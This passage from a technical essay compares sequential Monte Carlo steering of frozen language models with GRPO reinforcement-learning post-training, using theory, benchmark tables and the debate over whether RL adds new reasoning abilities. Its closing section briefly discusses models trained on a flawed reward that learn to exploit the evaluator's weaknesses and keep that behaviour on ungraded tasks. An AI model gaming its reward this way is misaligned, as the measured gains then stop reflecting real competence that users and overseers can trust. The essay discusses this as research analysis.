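SMC starts every prompt from the same base model, so what it finds on one prompt doesn't help on the next unless the user stores it in a value estimate or a context. Training stores it in the weights. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses this for a simplified language model that learns only its last layer. If the base model answers a kind of prompt correctly with probability α, best-of-N needs about 1/α draws on each such prompt. Training needs on the order of (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward checks in total, up to logarithmic factors, to raise the chance of success to 1 − ε, where γ is the margin by which the ideal weights score correct tokens above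 wrong ones. After training, later prompts of the same kind need about one draw each, instead of about 100 when α is 1%.

Training can also reach a distant target in short steps. In the 500-token example, the target's KL divergence from the base model is 10.1 nats, and choosing among complete samples takes at least tens of thousands of draws. Five rounds of training could instead raise the probability of "a" by 0.02 each. Because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, each round covers only about 0.4 nats, for which exp(D) is 1.5. Each round samples from the model that the previous round produced, so the texts it needs are never extremely rare under the current model. SMC also divides the distance into steps, one for each part of the text, but it has to repeat them for every query.

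### Reinforcement learning needs successes too

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the standard reinforcement learning method for reasoning, draws a group of answers from the model for each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The result determines how strongly the update raises or lowers that answer's probability. If one answer in 16 succeeds, its result is 3.9 and each failure's is −0.26.

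Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if all 16 attempts in a group fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, this happens 98.4% of the time. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts gets about two successes in a run of 2 million samples.

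Reinforcement learning therefore faces the same barrier as best-of-N. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, when only finished answers are rewarded, the number of reward checks needed to go beyond what the base model can find may grow exponentially with the length of the answer. In their model, checking each step avoids this exponential growth. For example, guessing a particular sequence of 30 binary choices takes about a billion attempts, but with a check after each choice it takes about 60. An SMC sampler could use the same checks as its value estimate, so they don't give training an advantage over steering.

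Training can even make the best answer less likely than it was under the base model. Suppose the base model has a 10% chance of giving the best answer, which has reward 1, an 80% chance of giving a decent answer with reward 0.9, and a 10% chance of giving an answer with reward 0. A gradient step favours an answer according to both how common and how good it is. If the model has one adjustable score per answer, a step of size 1 raises the average reward from 0.82 to 0.83 but lowers the probability of the best answer from 10% to 9.7%.

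*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a problem where the base model needs at most six draws on average to find the best answer, yet training makes that answer extremely rare while the reward keeps rising. The paper calls this coverage collapse. The number of training steps needed to come within ε of the best reward grows exponentially in 1/√ε, even with exact gradients and a KL penalty of any strength. A penalty weak enough to allow the best final model is too weak to keep the best answer from becoming rare during training.

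Their remedy is to replace the reference model in the KL penalty with the latest trained model at regular intervals. If each round reaches its optimum, k rounds produce a distribution proportional to π_ref·exp(k·r/β), which is the target for a penalty k times weaker. Each round can therefore stay close to its own reference while the model moves far from π_ref over many rounds. With a pass-or-fail reward, exp(1/β) = 10 and an initial success rate of 0.1%, four ideal rounds raise the success rate to 91%. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that the number of samples and steps needed by several methods of this kind, including a simplified GRPO, depends on how often the base model finds a best answer. The result guarantees that training preserves the base model's ability to find such answers, but not that training extends it. As in the previous theorem, the proof covers models that learn on top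 of fixed features.

Training on demonstrations can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers per problem to find the limit of what each of five models could solve. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the model solved after a little over 32 attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve in 256. They trained the model briefly on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then ran GRPO on a wider selection. On average, this raised pass@256, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 256 attempts, by 9.8 percentage points over the base model, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5. Because the teacher's solutions added outside information, the gain doesn't show what reinforcement learning can find unaided.

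### Results against trained models

Markovic-Voronov and colleagues compare their SMC method with GRPO on three 7-billion-parameter models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one returned answer.

| Model and benchmark | Base model | GRPO | SMC without lookahead | SMC with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 74.0 | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 56.1 | 78.7 | 87.8 |
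| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.4 | 32.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 78.5 | 75.6 | 78.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 53.7 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 39.9 | 38.4 | 42.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 36.2 | 49.2 | 51.6 | 60.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | 41.5 | 52.4 | 62.8 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GPQA | 33.3 | 33.3 | 38.8 | 42.4 |

SMC with lookahead scores highest in eight of the nine rows. (The paper's abstract gives 78.4% instead of 79.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500.) The GRPO scores come from earlier work, and those for the two Qwen models match the scores of Karan and Du, who trained on problems from the same collection as MATH500, so only the MATH500 rows test GRPO on the subject it was trained for. In those rows, SMC without lookahead scores lower than GRPO on both Qwen models. Adding lookahead and rewriting weak particles puts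 SMC ahead on one model and almost level on the other.

On HumanEval, SMC also had the advantage of running unit tests on programs while writing them, and unit tests determine the final score. These tests account for most of SMC's lead over GRPO, since SMC without lookahead already solves 78.7% of problems with Qwen2.5-7B. The GRPO model was trained on mathematics and wrote each program once, without running it.

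SMC also used more compute. For each problem, it used 16 particles plus rollouts and rewrites, while the GRPO model gave one answer. In its largest test, on 82 HumanEval problems, SMC solved 94% with about 144,000 tokens per problem, equivalent to 47 answers of the maximum length. A fairer test would let the GRPO model use the same number of tokens to generate several answers, then use the same reward to choose among them.

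Azizi and colleagues compare GRPO, a fine-tuning method, with Power-SMC, which steers a frozen model without tests or a reward model. Power-SMC targets the fourth power of the base model's probability and returns one of 64 particles. It solved 71.5% of MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B and 76.1% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, compared with 74.0% and 78.0% for GRPO. Picking the most probable of 64 independent texts gave 67.0% and 71.4%. Power-SMC was also two to three points behind GRPO on GPQA, but it led on HumanEval by 22.0 and 10.3 points.

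The larger HumanEval lead is doubtful. Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0% for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B, which is above the 56.1% they give for GRPO, so either training on mathematics made the model worse at programming or the two figures come from different test conditions. Karan and Du report the same 56.1% for GRPO but only 32.9% for the untrained model. Their table also gives the two untrained Qwen models identical scores on HumanEval and on GPQA, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Another GRPO baseline was certainly weak. Karan and Du's largest reported lead for power sampling, 59.8 points on HumanEval, is over a version of Phi-3.5-mini whose score had fallen from 21.3% to 13.4% with training.

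Sampling has a clearer advantage when each method gets several attempts. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Power-SMC reached a pass@16 of about 98%, while GRPO levelled off near 90% after seven or eight attempts. But Power-SMC generates 1,024 texts over 16 attempts, while GRPO generates only 16. GRPO's early plateau suggests that more attempts would close the gap only slowly, though the experiment does not test this.

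Sampling falls much further short of training when the trained model is stronger. Zhang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on a larger set of mathematics problems and compared them with Karan and Du's power sampling. On MATH500, power sampling achieved only 18% to 27% of the gain from training, measured from ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6. A similar calculation with Karan and Du's figures, using their low-temperature results as the baseline, gives 61% and 70% for the two Qwen2.5 models.

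Power sampling brought no consistent gain on AIME problems, partly because the sampler raised the share of answers that ended without a result from 12.2% to 22.4%. Power sampling does not use information about correctness, so this result does not show that SMC with a good reward would do as badly.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

In 2025, Yue and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens what the base model can already do, because the base model catches up with the trained model when both get many attempts. Liu and colleagues, who developed a method called ProRL, replied the same year that longer training lets a model solve some problems on which the base model fails even after extensive sampling. Both claims have since gained support.

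As evidence of sharpening, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered correctly only after training. The untrained model solved every one of them within 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5% per sample. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on 120 harder AIME problems. Training raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 10.3% to 19.8% with one attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%.

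A few changed tokens can also account for most of the gain from training. Zhang and colleagues built a decoder that samples from the base model except where the two models' most likely tokens differ, where it uses the trained model's. About 4% of its tokens came from the trained model, and it recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% by itself. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an even larger effect from fixing the first two tokens, which can bring a base model close to its trained counterpart.

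Because the changes are sparse, a value estimate used for steering would have to be right at only a few points. But the base model did not supply the right tokens itself. After the same opening, using its own top choices at the points of disagreement gave less than a third of the extra benefit of borrowing the trained model's tokens. Using a fixed rule to insert "Wait", a word the trained model often uses to check its work, cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. A frozen model needs an outside score to determine which word helps at which point.

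The clearest evidence for new abilities comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model to shorten strings of symbols one rule at a time. They then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions did not fit in its 256-token limit, so it had to invent shortcuts that combine several rules, such as replacing "bae" with "a" in one step instead of two. At the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. Reinforcement learning made such problems reliably solvable within 16 attempts. Because the rules are known, they could check the shortcuts, and most were valid. They found a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits, and the learned shortcuts carried over to a type of problem never required in training.

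These findings can both be right, because many small improvements in probability can add up to a practical new ability. Suppose a useful shortcut appears 1% of the time, and a hard problem needs four of them in a row. The base model then solves the hard problem once in 100 million attempts. On easier problems that need only one shortcut, it succeeds about once in 100 attempts, which is often enough to train on. If training raises the shortcut's probability to 90%, the model solves the hard problem 66% of the time. Training only made a step the base model could already take more likely, but no realistic number of complete samples from the base model would have produced the solution.

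SMC could also progress one shortcut at a time, using a few hundred draws, if its score increased with each shortcut. It could learn such a score from the same easy problems. In practice, the two methods would then differ in where they store what they learn, with fine-tuning using the policy and SMC using the value estimate, and in how well each of these generalises to harder problems.

The usual tests cannot settle the dispute completely. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses include the right one about 23% of the time, and a base model's pass@256 may count problems that it solved only by lucky guesses. Cai and colleagues point to studies that also judge the reasoning, whose results are more favourable to reinforcement learning. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that training cannot create texts whose initial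 probability is exactly zero, and that finite sampling can lose rare ones. It also concludes that the severity of these limits depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

### Training on the sampler's output

A developer can also use SMC to produce training data. The trained model π_θ then imitates texts drawn from π*, which means minimising

KL(π*‖π_θ) = constant − E_π*[log π_θ(y)].

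The second term is ordinary next-token training on the sampled texts. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in reinforcement learning, which affects the variety of the outputs. A model that never wrote the "No" answers in the earlier example would have an infinite divergence in this direction, compared with 0.69 nats in the reinforcement learning direction.

The trained model can then serve as the proposal for another round of SMC, with the importance weights correcting for the change. Each round may need fewer particles, until a single draw is good enough. Since the texts from one run often share an opening, it is safest to train on only one text from each run. At 32 particles per run, 2 million samples yield 62,500 training texts.

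Imitation also copies mistakes that the reward does not penalise. Abdulsalam and colleagues tested the simplest version, in which the model draws complete answers and trains only on the successful ones. This method improved faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off. A successful answer can contain an invalid step, and the method trains on that step too. GRPO also uses the failures, so it lowers the probability of steps that appear more often in failed answers than in successful ones. Better sampling would not stop imitation from copying invalid steps, because when the reward depends only on the final answer, π* also includes answers that succeed despite an invalid step.

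Another compromise is to train only the value estimate. In one version of Nguyen and colleagues' particle sampler, a small network is trained on rollouts to predict their result from the base model's internal state. The base model stays frozen, and the sampler avoids most of the computation needed for lookahead. For diffusion models, the value network in *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* adds less than 5% to the compute of one pass through the base model. It also improved results when the proposal was already fine-tuned, so the two kinds of training can complement each other.

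### What training can damage

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which affects every later answer, including answers to prompts unrelated to the reward. For example, Phi-3.5-mini's programming score dropped after training on mathematics. Training also reduces variety. Zhang and colleagues counted an average of 15.6 different openings among 16 answers to the same AIME problem from the base model, and 3.2 from the trained one. Their hybrid decoder averaged 9.7 and reached a pass@256 of 67.5%, about six points above the trained model. Much of the gain in accuracy therefore does not require the full loss of variety.

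Training can also build the errors of a flawed reward into the weights. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* warns that the less independent the reward is of the model being trained, the more the measured gains depend on exploitable weaknesses in the evaluator. SMC can exploit the same weaknesses, but the effect ends when the user turns the reward off, while a trained model may keep the learned behaviour on tasks that nobody grades.
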